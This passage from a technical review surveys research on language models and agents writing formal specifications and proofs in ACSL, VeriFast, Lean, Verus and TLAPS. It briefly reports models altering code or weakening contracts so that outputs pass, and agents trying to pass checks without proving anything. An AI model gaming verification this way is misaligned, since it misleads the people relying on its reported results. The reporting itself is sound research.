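| 0 | 0 | 407 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 7 | 40 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
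| 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Each iteration moves one digit from D(num) to sum, as the second equation allows. When the loop stops, num is 0, so the first equation gives sum = D(num₀).

In ACSL, the writer can define D as a recursive function and add the two equations as lemmas, which the verifier has to prove. Alternatively, the writer can declare D without defining it and state the equations as axioms, which the verifier accepts without proof.

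Axioms are shorter but riskier, because the verifier accepts them without proof. Suppose a model omits the division by 10 on the right-hand side and writes D(n) = (n mod 10) + D(n). For n = 1 this gives D(1) = 1 + D(1), which is impossible. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the verifier could now "prove" any program correct. If the model had stated the equation as a lemma, the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake.

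These constructs are more abstract than plain contracts, but they are not higher-order in the strict sense, because D is one particular function and n ranges over numbers. A higher-order specification would quantify over functions. For example, it could state a property of the sum of f(d) over all digits d that holds for every function f.

### Four sets of constructs in ACSL

Chen and colleagues had six language models annotate 49 small C programs, which range from simple arithmetic to sorting. The programs also contain code that calls the function being specified, so a contract too weak for the caller tends to fail. The models worked with four sets of constructs. The first had only basic ones, such as preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The second added predicates, functions and lemmas, and the third had axioms instead of lemmas. For both, the prompt required the model to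 use some of the additions. The fourth set allowed all the constructs but didn't require any beyond the basic ones.

When a check failed, either a program deleted the annotations that the verifier had rejected, or the model rewrote the specification with the verifier's messages in its prompt. Each model made five attempts at each program. In the table, a program counts as verified if at least one attempt succeeded and as stable if at least two did. The figures are averages over five models and exclude GPT-3.5-Turbo, which often ignored the instruction to use the richer constructs.

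| Allowed constructs | Verified, with deletion | Stable, with deletion | Verified, with rewriting | Stable, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 31.8 | 29.4 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| With lemmas | 34.6 | 30.0 | 39.0 | 36.0 |
| With axioms | 33.4 | 26.8 | 38.8 | 35.4 |
| All | 37.0 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 36.4 |

Allowing all constructs led to about five more verified programs with deletion, but only two more with rewriting. Chen and colleagues explain that deleting an almost correct annotation permanently loses the information in it. A richer initial specification has more left after deletion. Rewriting can add missing information later, so the choice of constructs matters less. Each of the first three sets of constructs also led to the verification of some programs that the others missed.

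Richer constructs made success less repeatable. With axioms and deletion, 20% of the verified programs passed only once in five attempts, compared with 8% for basic constructs. Axioms with deletion also had a lower stable count than basic constructs alone. Chen and colleagues found that specifications with axioms varied more between attempts than those with other constructs, and deletion can't correct a faulty axiom.

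They also took longer. With deletion, running time rose by 19% for the set with lemmas and by 31% for the set with axioms, but by only 5% for the full set. The full set probably added less time because a model could use a simple construct wherever one was enough. With rewriting, the increases were 5%, 14% and 2%, in the same order, although rewriting more than doubled the running time for every set.

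Chen and colleagues warn that a bad axiom can invalidate a whole verification. But they count every program that the verifier accepted, including any that passed only because its axioms contradicted each other. The set with lemmas avoids this problem and still verified 2.8 more programs than the basic set with deletion and 1.6 more with rewriting, so at least part of the benefit is real.

### Agents that revise earlier contracts

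In a larger program, a verifier may report an error far from its cause. Suppose the digit-sum function's contract guarantees only that the result is at least 0. The function passes verification against this contract, but if a second function uses the digit sum to validate an account number, the proof of the second function fails, and no change to that function's annotations will fix it. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that can trace such a failure back to the earlier contract and strengthen it. One agent also looks for specifications that pass the verifier but are too weak. The agents may edit annotations but not the code.

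On 50 programs from 14 real C repositories, SpecAgent with DeepSeek-V4 scored 96.8% for precision (the share of what it wrote that was correct) and 89.0% for recall (the share of what it should have written that it did write). It did substantially better than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.6. In a separate test, SpecAgent's annotations were strong enough to verify 604 of 811 properties, compared with 523 for the best competing system.

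Passing the verifier is a weaker measure of success, because an incomplete specification can still pass. In tests of *Path2Spec* (2026), another specification generator, 89.6% of the specifications written with GPT-5 passed verification, but only 65.9% were complete when compared with reference specifications. Language models may not be the best tool for routine safety annotations. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) compared five methods and found rule-based tools more reliable. Language models produced a wider range of annotations, but their results were less consistent.

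### Linked structures and separation logic

Many C programs keep data in structures linked by pointers, and a function on numbers such as D can't describe these. VeriFast, a verifier for C, Java and Rust, handles them with separation logic, on which the xv6 proof also relied. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, give the example of a function that appends a value to a linked list. Each node of the list holds a value and the address of the next node, and the last node holds 0 instead of an address. In simplified form, a predicate for the part of the list from node a up to node b is

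seg(a, b) = (a = b) ∨ (a ≠ 0 ∧ ∃v ∃n. a.value ↦ v ∗ a.next ↦ n ∗ seg(n, b))

and the whole list is seg(head, 0). The definition is recursive, like that of D, but it also expresses ownership: code that holds seg(a, b) may read and change the nodes in that segment. Because ∗ joins only separate pieces of memory, no node can appear twice, so the list can't loop back on itself.

VeriFast does not reliably apply such a definition on its own. Before the code reads head.next, an annotation has to "open" the predicate, which replaces it with its definition. A later annotation has to "close" it again. The loop that walks to the end of the list needs an invariant that divides the list into the nodes already passed, the current node and the rest. A lemma, with its own proof by induction, then rejoins the pieces.

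All this takes 34 lines of annotation for 16 lines of code, yet the contract specifies only that the function takes a list without loops and returns one. A function that returned the list unchanged would also satisfy it. The predicate would have to record the list's contents as well for the contract to require the new value at the end.

Fan and colleagues tested models on 303 functions from 60 C programs. The researchers wrote ten of the programs themselves so that no model could have seen them in training. The models received three versions of each function, with its intended behaviour described in English, in a formal contract, or in a formal contract with further details that the proof needs, such as limits on integers. The models had to supply the missing annotations.

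A first trial tested GPT-4o with eight prompting methods on the 45 functions from the new programs. These methods applied each of four prompt styles either to a whole program or to one function at a time. The best method handled one function at a time and added passages from VeriFast's tutorial and example programs that shared words with the task. It verified 64% of the functions, and no other method exceeded 56%. A second trial narrowed ten models to three, which were then tested on all 303 functions.

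| Main feature of the function | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other memory reasoning | 51.0% | 54.1% | 48.6% |
| Recursive predicates | 28.9% | 42.0% | 21.9% |
| Concurrency | 10.4% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Loops | 9.4% | 21.4% | 3.4% |
| All functions | 29.8% | 39.7% | 24.5% |

Of the 2,727 outputs, 31.4% passed. The rate was 24.6% when the behaviour was described in English, 29.5% with a formal contract and 39.9% with the detailed contract. These figures include any outputs that passed after the model altered the task. Models changed what the code did in 9% of outputs and weakened or otherwise altered the contract in about 8%. Of the 116 weakened contracts, 114 came from English descriptions.

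Fan and colleagues then repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Only 6% were logical errors, such as a loop invariant too weak to imply the postcondition. Another 23% were syntax or type errors. In the remaining 71%, the annotations were logically sound but did not give VeriFast the information it needed. Usually VeriFast could not find a piece of memory that the code was about to use, often because an "open", a "close" or a lemma was missing. VeriFast has an option that inserts some of these automatically, and it could have fixed 39% of the errors in opening and closing.

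Most failures therefore came from bookkeeping for one verifier, VeriFast. The models could not correct these errors because they made only one attempt per version of each function and did not receive VeriFast's error messages. The agents that verified xv6 wrote far longer proofs in separation logic, but those agents were newer and could try again after every error.

### Writing a specification piece by piece

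*Expecto*, a system from the Korean university KAIST, starts from an English description and has the model define one concept at a time. Its language extends that of the verifier Dafny and includes operations such as *map*, *filter* and *fold*, which take a function as an argument and apply it across a list. But the quantifiers range only over data, so you can't write "for every function" in a specification.

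*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) uses a programming puzzle as an example. A grid contains some walls, and a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column. The program must report whether one bomb can clear the grid and, if so, where to put it. The model first writes the top level of the specification. If the answer is yes, the reported position must be valid and a bomb there must destroy all the walls. If the answer is no, there must be no valid position where a bomb would destroy them all. At this stage the model describes "valid" and "destroys all the walls" only in English, and it formalizes them later.

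An SMT solver can check the specification before it is finished by treating the undefined parts as unknown functions. Suppose the model counts rows and columns from 0 and defines a valid position in an n × m grid by 0 ≤ x < n and 0 ≤ y < m. The puzzle's example has a 1 × 1 grid with the correct answer (1, 1). Since 1 < 1 is false, the specification rejects this answer however "destroys all the walls" is later defined. The solver reports the conflict, and the model corrects the definition immediately. Expecto also generates three candidate definitions at each step, so it can switch to another if one fails.

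Lee and Heo compared Expecto, running on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, with NL2Postcond, an earlier system that writes assertions in an ordinary programming language. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted every correct test answer and rejected more than half of the wrong ones, which they made by shuffling answers between tests.

| Method | HumanEval+ (164 basic problems) | APPS (127 harder problems) |
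|---|---|---|
| Expecto with three example answers | 103 | 59 |
| Expecto without example answers | 93 | 40 |
| Expecto's language, whole specification at once | 74 | 28 |
| NL2Postcond, detailed prompt | 86 | 24 |
| NL2Postcond, simple prompt | 83 | 21 |

When the model wrote the whole specification at once in Expecto's language, it did worse on the basic problems than NL2Postcond did with Python assertions. Lee and Heo attribute this partly to the unfamiliar language, which led to many malformed specifications. When the model worked piece by piece, it did clearly better than NL2Postcond, even without example answers. The full method made 27 model calls per APPS problem, compared with 3.5 for a version that wrote the whole specification at once and used the same checks.

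The threshold for rejecting wrong answers is lenient, but Expecto kept its lead when Lee and Heo made it stricter. Real software was much harder. They gave Expecto the documentation and code for each of 501 Java methods involved in known bugs. Only 42 of its specifications accepted the correct behaviour and exposed the bug, compared with at most 14 for NL2Postcond. Another 401 accepted the correct behaviour but were too weak to expose the bug.

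### Contracts in Lean

Lean's logic is higher-order, so a model writing Lean has every construct available. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with an English description, a program, a reference specification and tests. One task is to remove the element at position k from an array. The precondition is that k is smaller than the array's length. The postcondition requires that the result is one element shorter, that elements before position k stay the same, and that later elements move one place to the left. Without the last requirement, a program could turn [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] into [1, 2, 4, 4] when asked to remove the 3.

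A generated specification counts as correct if it allows exactly the same programs as the reference. The evaluator first tries to prove this with an AI prover and uses tests if that fails. In one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of tasks, correct programs for 72.6% and correct proofs for 4.9%. Postconditions were generally harder to write than preconditions. Seeing the reference program barely helped models write specifications and sometimes hurt, whereas seeing the reference specification helped them write programs. Ye and colleagues suggest that details in the code distract the model or lead it to write an overly strict specification.

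Scores have risen quickly since then. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 86.6% with Claude Opus 4.5. Their system, VeriSpecGen, links each clause of a specification to a requirement in the description, so it can repair only the clause that caused a failure. Feng and colleagues generated specifications for 188 of the tasks using GPT-5.2 and LeetProof's random testing. An AI prover proved 150 of them equivalent to the reference. Feng and colleagues inspected the other 38 by hand and attributed 16 to faulty references, 14 to harmless differences in preconditions and three to ambiguous descriptions, which left five incorrect specifications.

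The evaluator may be causing some of the remaining failures. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) reports a generated postcondition for run-length encoding, which compresses a text by counting repeated letters. In three of the five tests that used correct answers, VERINA's evaluator could not decide whether the postcondition accepted the answer. A differently worded postcondition passed all five.

Lean's larger vocabulary does not seem to cause current models to make many formal errors. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in four setups, and Lean accepted its specifications as well formed for 85% to 96% of VERINA's tasks. On CLEVER, a similar benchmark, the range was lower, at 69% to 90%, partly because some setups often returned no specification.

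VERINA tests whether a model can write a single contract for a short, carefully described function. In *VeriBench*, the agents Codex, Claude Code and Leanstral-v2 instead had to decide what to state about programs. They wrote their own Lean theorems, and no agent scored above 0.11 for how well its theorems covered the reference theorems.

### Which models benefit from richer constructs?

Chen and colleagues report averages, but the results differed greatly between models. The table shows how many of the 49 programs each model verified, first with basic constructs and then with all constructs.

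| Model | Deletion: basic → all | Rewriting: basic → all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21 → 19 | 26 → 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27 → 35 | 31 → 38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 → 32 | 35 → 35 |
| GPT-4o | 28 → 35 | 35 → 35 |
| GPT-5 | 32 → 40 | 39 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 → 43 | 47 → 47 |

Extra constructs hurt the weakest model and helped most of the others, at least with deletion. GPT-5 also became more reliable. With deletion, it verified 39 programs at least twice, up from 28. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost nothing, but with rewriting and only basic constructs, it had already verified 47 of the 49 programs. The test is therefore too easy to show how much today's stronger models would gain from extra constructs.

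The VeriFast results suggest that a model's ability matters more when a proof needs complex annotations. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4o by about 6 percentage points on the simplest group of functions, but by 18 on loops and 20 on recursive predicates. A weak model may do better with simple contracts where those are enough. Simple contracts are not enough for a digit sum or a linked list, so in those cases it is better to give the model error messages and let it write one definition at a time.

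The evidence favours letting capable models use rich constructs without requiring them to. Axioms are the exception, because a verifier accepts them without proof, so a false one can go undetected. Making lemmas optional and excluding axioms might keep most of the benefit without that risk, but Chen and colleagues did not test this combination.

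## Can AI find the proofs that automated tools cannot?

The case for rich logics depends on AI finding most of the proofs that automatic tools cannot. Agents verified xv6, but two experts directed them for 102 days. Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure how well agents prove properties of TLA+ specifications without such help, and their results differ widely.

### Thousands of temporal proofs in Verus

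*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) collected TLA+ modules from 838 public code repositories. It paired each module with one property at a time, giving 16,459 pairs, and translated them into Verus using an embedding of temporal logic based on Anvil's.

Two methods were used to translate the TLA+ modules into Verus. In the first, a program called TranSpec applies fixed rules to each TLA+ construct. TranSpec has to infer the details that Verus needs but TLA+ leaves out. For instance, TLA+ has no types, so TranSpec must work out whether f[x] refers to a function, a list or a table. It also has to choose triggers for the SMT solver. In the second method, a language model writes the translation and another model reviews it. The translating model copes better than TranSpec with unusual syntax, and it can add assumptions that the module's author recorded only in TLC's configuration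 file. Neither method guarantees that the Verus version means the same as the original.

| | TranSpec | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs attempted | 16,459 | 16,459 |
| Usable proof tasks | 5,160 | 12,352 |
| Tasks given to the prover | 5,160 | 500 |
| Tasks proved | 3,094 | 492 |

The prover was a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, working with a second model that reviewed its progress. A proof cost about $2 on average. The 98% success rate in the last column does not apply to the language model's other translations, because Strelbytska and colleagues drew the 500 tasks from pairs they had already proved in TranSpec's version. The 60% rate for TranSpec probably understates the prover's ability, because some of the unproved properties are false. The system can't reliably tell a false property from one that is hard to prove.

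The prover succeeded on 65% of TranSpec's invariance tasks but only 38% of its liveness tasks. Some of that difference may come from false properties, since a liveness property is usually false if the module lacks the right fairness assumption.

A smaller test avoids the problem. Strelbytska and colleagues chose 40 tasks that they knew to be provable, ten of each type, and gave them to eleven models. The models wrote only the proof and could revise it after each failed check, up to a limit of ten checks. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows how many of the 110 model-task pairs for each type were solved.

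| Type of property | Example for the lock server | TranSpec version | Language-model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Two clients never hold the lock together | 75 | 75 |
| Correct types | The queue is always a list of clients | 73 | 75 |
| Other safety | A client gets the lock only if it was free just before | 76 | 78 |
| Liveness | The server eventually grants every request | 58 | 62 |

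Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved all 40 tasks in both versions. The selection favoured Opus 5, because an Opus model had found the original proofs, but that does not explain the OpenAI model's perfect score. Liveness was harder for weaker models. GPT-5.6-terra solved all ten invariance tasks in TranSpec's version but only four of the liveness tasks.

The liveness and invariance tasks were almost equally long on average, so length does not explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from Verus, because the embedding turns temporal operators into quantifiers, which need triggers. On liveness tasks that a model never solved, 24% of the attempts ended with a trigger error, compared with 6% to 11% for the other types. The sample is small, with only ten liveness tasks, and four of them came from one repository. Liveness was still the hardest type when Strelbytska and colleagues left that repository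 out.

### Properties of real systems in TLAPS

In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) left the specifications in TLA+ and had agents write proofs for TLAPS. A TLAPS proof is a hierarchy of steps, and TLAPS passes each step to automatic provers. These include the SMT solver Z3, the proof assistant Isabelle, and LS4, a prover for propositional temporal logic. The agent must divide the argument into steps these provers can handle. It can also run model checkers to test an invariant before trying to prove it. If a property is false, the agent can succeed by giving a counterexample.

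The two groups disagree about how well TLAPS supports liveness proofs. Strelbytska and colleagues consider its support too limited, which is partly why they moved to Verus. Cheng and colleagues reply that this view is based on a misunderstanding of how TLAPS divides up temporal reasoning, and their agents proved liveness properties in it.

The full collection has 265 properties from 95 specifications. Cheng and colleagues retire tasks that have become too easy, and they tested agents on the 70 properties that remained. They ran four OpenAI models in the coding agent Codex, with three attempts each. The table shows the two best models at their highest reasoning effort.

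| Specification | Lines | Properties | Proved by GPT-6.1 Sol | Proved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASH, a protocol for processor caches | 623 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| OpenAddressing, a hash table | 356 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| PirateShip, a consensus protocol | 586 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| etcd's version of Raft | 601 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| ZooKeeper, as a protocol and as implemented | 994 and 1,840 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
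| Six others | 361 to 1,251 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 70 | 31 | 30 |

Between them, the two models proved half of the properties (35). Money was not the main obstacle. Sol's three attempts at every property cost $329 in total, and at its lowest effort setting it still proved 25 properties for $98.

Sol did better on liveness than on safety, proving eight of nine liveness properties but only 23 of 60 safety properties. The eight liveness properties it proved all concern FLASH, and each requires that a certain message eventually arrive or that a request eventually finish. For one type of message, the agent's argument follows the pattern of Lamport's rule WF1, with delivery as the weakly fair action. The other seven proofs repeat this pattern or combine several such steps.

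No model proved the ninth liveness property, which concerns processors that keep their cached memory maps consistent. It requires that no processor get stuck forever. The proof needs many connected stages because it has to show that every loop ends and that every lock a processor waits for eventually becomes free. Astra proved the corresponding safety property with 30 auxiliary lemmas. For the liveness property, it could not show that the steps named in the fairness assumptions were possible when they needed to be, and it submitted a one-line proof that failed. How hard a property is to prove seems to depend more on how many facts the proof must connect than on whether the property is a safety or a liveness property.

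### How an agent proved that Raft has one leader per term

The database etcd keeps copies of its data on several servers, and the servers use the protocol Raft to agree on the order of updates. Raft divides time into numbered terms. A server that wants to lead moves to a new term and asks the others for votes. It becomes leader if it gets votes from a majority. The property to prove is that no term has two leaders:

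∀i ∀j. leader(i) ∧ leader(j) ∧ term(i) = term(j) → i = j

Informally, the property holds because any two majorities share a server, and a server votes for only one candidate per term. But the formula doesn't mention votes, so it is not an inductive invariant. Suppose three servers, A, B and C, are in term 5. A is leader with votes from A and B, while C is still a candidate but has votes from B and C. This state has only one leader, but C can become a second leader at the next step. B has voted twice in this state, so no real run reaches it, and a stronger invariant has to exclude it.

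GPT-6 Astra wrote each vote as a triple (v, t, c), meaning that server v voted for candidate c in term t. A vote exists if it is in a reply that v has prepared, in a reply that v has sent, or among the votes that a candidate or leader has collected. Simplified, the invariant has three parts:

1. **Majority.** If c is the leader in term t, then votes (v, t, c) exist from a majority of servers v.
2. **One choice.** If (v, t, c) and (v, t, d) both exist, then c = d.
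3. **Record.** If (v, t, c) exists, then v's current term is at least t. If it is exactly t, then v's own record names c as its choice.

The second part excludes the bad state, because B cannot have voted for both A and C. The third part makes the second part inductive. Suppose v is about to vote for d in its current term t, and an earlier vote (v, t, c) exists. By the third part, v's record contains c. Raft allows a server to vote again in the same term only for the candidate in its record, so d = c. When v moves to a higher term, it clears its record. This is safe because all its existing votes belong to lower terms and can't conflict with a vote in the new one.

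A server that restarts after a crash keeps only what it saved to disk. For votes that v has already sent, Astra therefore stated the third part in terms of v's saved term and saved choice. Otherwise a crash could erase the only record of a vote that a candidate had already received.

The agent proved that the invariant holds at the start, then proved one lemma for each kind of step, showing that the step preserves it. The original property follows quickly from the invariant. If A and C both lead in term 5, the first part of the invariant implies that each has a majority of votes. Some server v belongs to both majorities, so the votes (v, 5, A) and (v, 5, C) both exist, and the second part implies that A = C.

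Sol and Astra both proved this property at every effort level. The properties of etcd's logs were harder to prove. For example, no model proved that committed entries always survive. That proof requires tracking how logs change across many terms as well as who voted for whom.

### Where the agents got stuck

Cheng and colleagues sorted 2,068 failed attempts by cause. In 1,455 of them, the proof was incomplete, usually because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant or had not connected its lemmas to the goal. In another 537, the agent handed the whole property to the automatic provers without dividing it into steps, often after its own attempts had stalled. Syntax errors and time limits caused few failures. These totals include 840 failures from settings in which the two weaker models proved nothing, so individual cases are better evidence of what is difficult for strong models.

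One such case is a database protocol meant to make transactions serializable, meaning that concurrent transactions have the same effect as if they ran one at a time. Astra found a promising argument, which assigns each transaction a rank that increases along every dependency, so dependencies cannot form a cycle. It proved that its invariant implies serializability, but then tried to have the SMT solver prove in a single step that every action preserves the invariant. That step was too complex for the solver, because committing one transaction can abort others and change the locks, the history and several flags, but Astra kept resubmitting it. Astra had tested the invariant with TLC, but only on states that real runs reach, which does not show that the invariant is inductive.

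Choosing the right abstraction can matter more than effort. For two ZooKeeper properties about leadership, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of partial proofs on message queues and the origins of transactions, then ran out of budget. Astra ignored most of that detail. It treated both recorded votes and acknowledgements in transit as claims of support for a leader, and showed that each step preserves these claims. This let it prove both properties for the implementation. The success is notable because the agents that verified xv6 had been poor at inventing such concepts, but Astra proved none of the other seven properties in the ZooKeeper specification.

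No model proved the only refinement property in the test, which is that the Wildfire cache protocol implements the memory rules of the Alpha processor. These rules determine what value each read may return. A proof must match each read to the write that supplied its value and put concurrent operations in an order that the rules allow. In its best attempt, Sol split the problem into runs with and without memory requests, but proved only the case without requests, which has no operations to order.

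Trying to prove these specifications also exposed errors in them. While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems, 35 of which now have fixes. In MongoDB's specification, an agent found that one transaction could read data through two routers at different timestamps, which violates the specification's isolation guarantee. Engineers had model-checked the specification with only one router, so the error could not appear.

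Agents sometimes tried to pass a check without proving anything, and the graders in both benchmarks guard against this.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Strelbytska and colleagues kept only tasks that a model had already proved, while Cheng and colleagues retired most of theirs because models had proved them. Sol's 44% therefore covers only the hard tasks that remained. If agents had proved all 195 retired properties, Sol's 31 would bring the total to 226 of 265, or 85%. The true share is lower because some were retired for other reasons.

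Differences between models don't explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Terra, which was included in both tests, solved 30 of the 40 tasks in Verus, but only 15 of the 70 in TLAPS at maximum effort and none of the 70 at lower effort. The best models in the TLAPS test were also newer than those in the Verus test.

The specifications differ in substance as well. One repository in the Verus collection contained a protocol similar to Raft, again with the property that no term has two leaders. The prover first reported that the property was false and gave a ten-step run as a counterexample. The reviewing model found that the specification didn't allow even the first step, because it required the set of messages to have two different values at once. The prover succeeded on its next try, but only because no server in a cluster of two or more could ever become a candidate, so the proof needed no argument about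 majorities. Strelbytska and colleagues report that this kind of mistake recurs in their collection, so an unknown number of the 3,094 proofs may concern systems that hardly do anything.

Nobody ran the same tasks in both tools, so the results don't show whether Verus or TLAPS suits agents better. Neither benchmark tests secrecy or other multi-run properties.

### The same problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean

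Studies of ordinary programs allow a more direct comparison between tools. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested nine models on "vericoding", or writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. The models did best in Dafny and worst in Lean, but the sets of tasks differed between languages. Bursuc and colleagues had also translated many specifications automatically, and about 15% of the solved tasks in a sample they inspected had poor translations.

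*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by having experts write contracts with the same meaning in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms and data structures. These are harder than typical programming exercises because their correctness often depends on a whole structure. In a red-black tree, for example, verifying a rotation is fairly easy because it rearranges only a few nodes, but verifying an insertion requires showing that every path through the tree stays balanced.

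| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues: solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues: best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues: Gemini-3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues: GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |
| Zhao and colleagues: GPT-OSS-120B, ten series of attempts | 29% | 10% | 14% |

Zhao and colleagues count only programs that also implement the requested algorithm, as judged by a language model. Dafny still has an advantage when the languages are compared on the same problems. Whether Verus or Lean does better depends on the model being tested.

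Gemini-3 Flash's errors suggest why. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds, and most later failures were in the logic of the proof. In Verus, which combines Rust's rules with its own, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds. In Lean, the model often cited nonexistent lemmas or failed to apply existing ones. The shared contracts may have further disadvantaged Lean, because Zhao and colleagues avoided the recursive definitions that Lean users would often choose.

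### Lean proofs about programs in 2026

Results in Lean then improved quickly. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to divide a goal into lemmas and then prove them. Their system accepts a set of lemmas only if Lean confirms that together they imply the goal and random testing finds no counterexample to any of them. It then scores the set by how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal, measured by counting logical and program operators.

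One example is a function that finds the only element appearing once in a list where every other element appears twice. The goal contains 18 operators. One lemma, with 7 operators, covers the unique element, and another, with 8, covers the rest. The score is roughly the fractional reduction in operators from the goal to the hardest lemma, here 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. It serves as the model's reward in training and is used to rank the model's proposals during a proof search.

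This model proved 62% of the Lean tasks from AlgoVeri. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which runs Claude Fable 5 as an agent that can delegate lemmas to other agents. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. EasyProver settled all 77 AlgoVeri tasks by proving each statement or its negation.

The rise from 8% to 100% overstates the progress, because the tasks changed. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write both the program and the proof. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the programs in advance, and EasyProver likewise worked on fixed statements. Writing the program as well makes the task considerably harder. On tasks from an earlier Dafny benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 89% of the time when it only had to complete the proof, and 67% of the time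 on a smaller selection when it also had to write the program. A disproof also counts as settling a task, although it means the program does not meet its contract.

Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test. They had a model solve competitive programming problems in Rust and used the tool Aeneas to translate the solutions into Lean. The translated programs retain details that textbook versions leave out. Suppose a function averages two 32-bit numbers by adding them and halving the result. The average always fits into 32 bits, but the sum may not, so a proof that the function returns an answer has to rule out overflow. The translation also makes explicit how each loop changes its variables and each assignment changes an array.

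EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements about these programs, given 30 minutes for each. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of those that give explicit contracts. Many of the unproved statements may be true, but some may be false, since testing had removed only those with easily found counterexamples. EasyProver found neither a proof nor a disproof for 943 statements, the outcome that supporters of decidable logics want to avoid.

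### Is the gap between the tools closing?

Strong agents no longer have much trouble with Lean on textbook algorithms. None of these studies ran an equally strong agent on the Dafny and Verus versions of AlgoVeri, so the remaining gap between those tools and Lean is unknown. But since EasyProver settled every Lean task, the SMT-based tools have little room to do better, except in speed and cost.

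The tools are also becoming more alike. Lean's hammers send goals to SMT solvers, and Verus needs a library of proved lemmas to handle temporal logic. TLAPS combines a proof written by the user with automatic provers for each step. Agents in TLAPS-Bench could call an SMT solver at any time but still failed on more than half of the properties. They lacked an invariant or a way to divide the argument, which they would also have had to supply to an SMT-based verifier.

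If agents can write either kind of proof, Lean's smaller trusted base becomes a stronger reason to choose it, since researchers have found bugs in Z3, the solver that Dafny proofs depend on. It is less clear which tool an agent should use for translated Rust programs, because much of the difficulty lies in number ranges and array bounds, which SMT solvers often handle well. Giving the same programs and contracts to equally strong agents in Verus and Lean would test which tool works better.

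## How to tell whether a specification says what was meant

If agents can find most of the proofs, more of the remaining risk lies in the statements they prove. A proof that a system meets its specification is still valid if the specification is wrong. The three views disagree about which logics make errors in a specification easier to catch. Supporters of decidable logics point out that a program can compare two formulas and show a person where they differ. Supporters of rich logics reply that a formula is easier to review when it is short and close to the original wording. Supporters of reductions want people to review the rich version and leave the simpler versions to machines.

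*Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. One working group concluded that the field has no shared definitions of specification quality, and that universities teach too little validation, the work of comparing a formal model with the real world and with what people want.

### How well people read temporal formulas

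In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how people misunderstand LTL. They collected possible misconceptions from 90 students on a logic course, then tested two later classes and a group of researchers who had used LTL before. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with three lights, and the formulas were short.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
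|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Writing a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Participants did better when they only had to decide whether a given trace satisfies a formula. In that task, 82 of 728 answers (11%) showed a misconception. The tasks used different formulas, so the comparison is rough.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". For example, h₁ → X ¬h₁ constrains only the first state of a run, whereas G(h₁ → X ¬h₁) requires client 1 to release the lock after one step every time. When reading formulas, people had the most trouble with "until". About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought a U b allows b never to happen. Others thought a must become false when b becomes true, but a may stay true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues,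 2026) uses this last contrast to introduce a tutoring program based on the misconceptions.

Experts also made a subtler mistake. Suppose client 1 must hold the lock in exactly one state of a run. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students gave answers of this form:

F(h₁ ∧ X G ¬h₁)

This formula describes only the last state in which client 1 holds the lock, so client 1 could have held it many times before. A correct formula also excludes earlier states:

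¬h₁ U (h₁ ∧ X G ¬h₁)

A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected more than 3,000 answers. One group, 24 people recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics, made mistakes in 34% of the formulas they wrote, 20% of their explanations and 8% of their judgements about traces.

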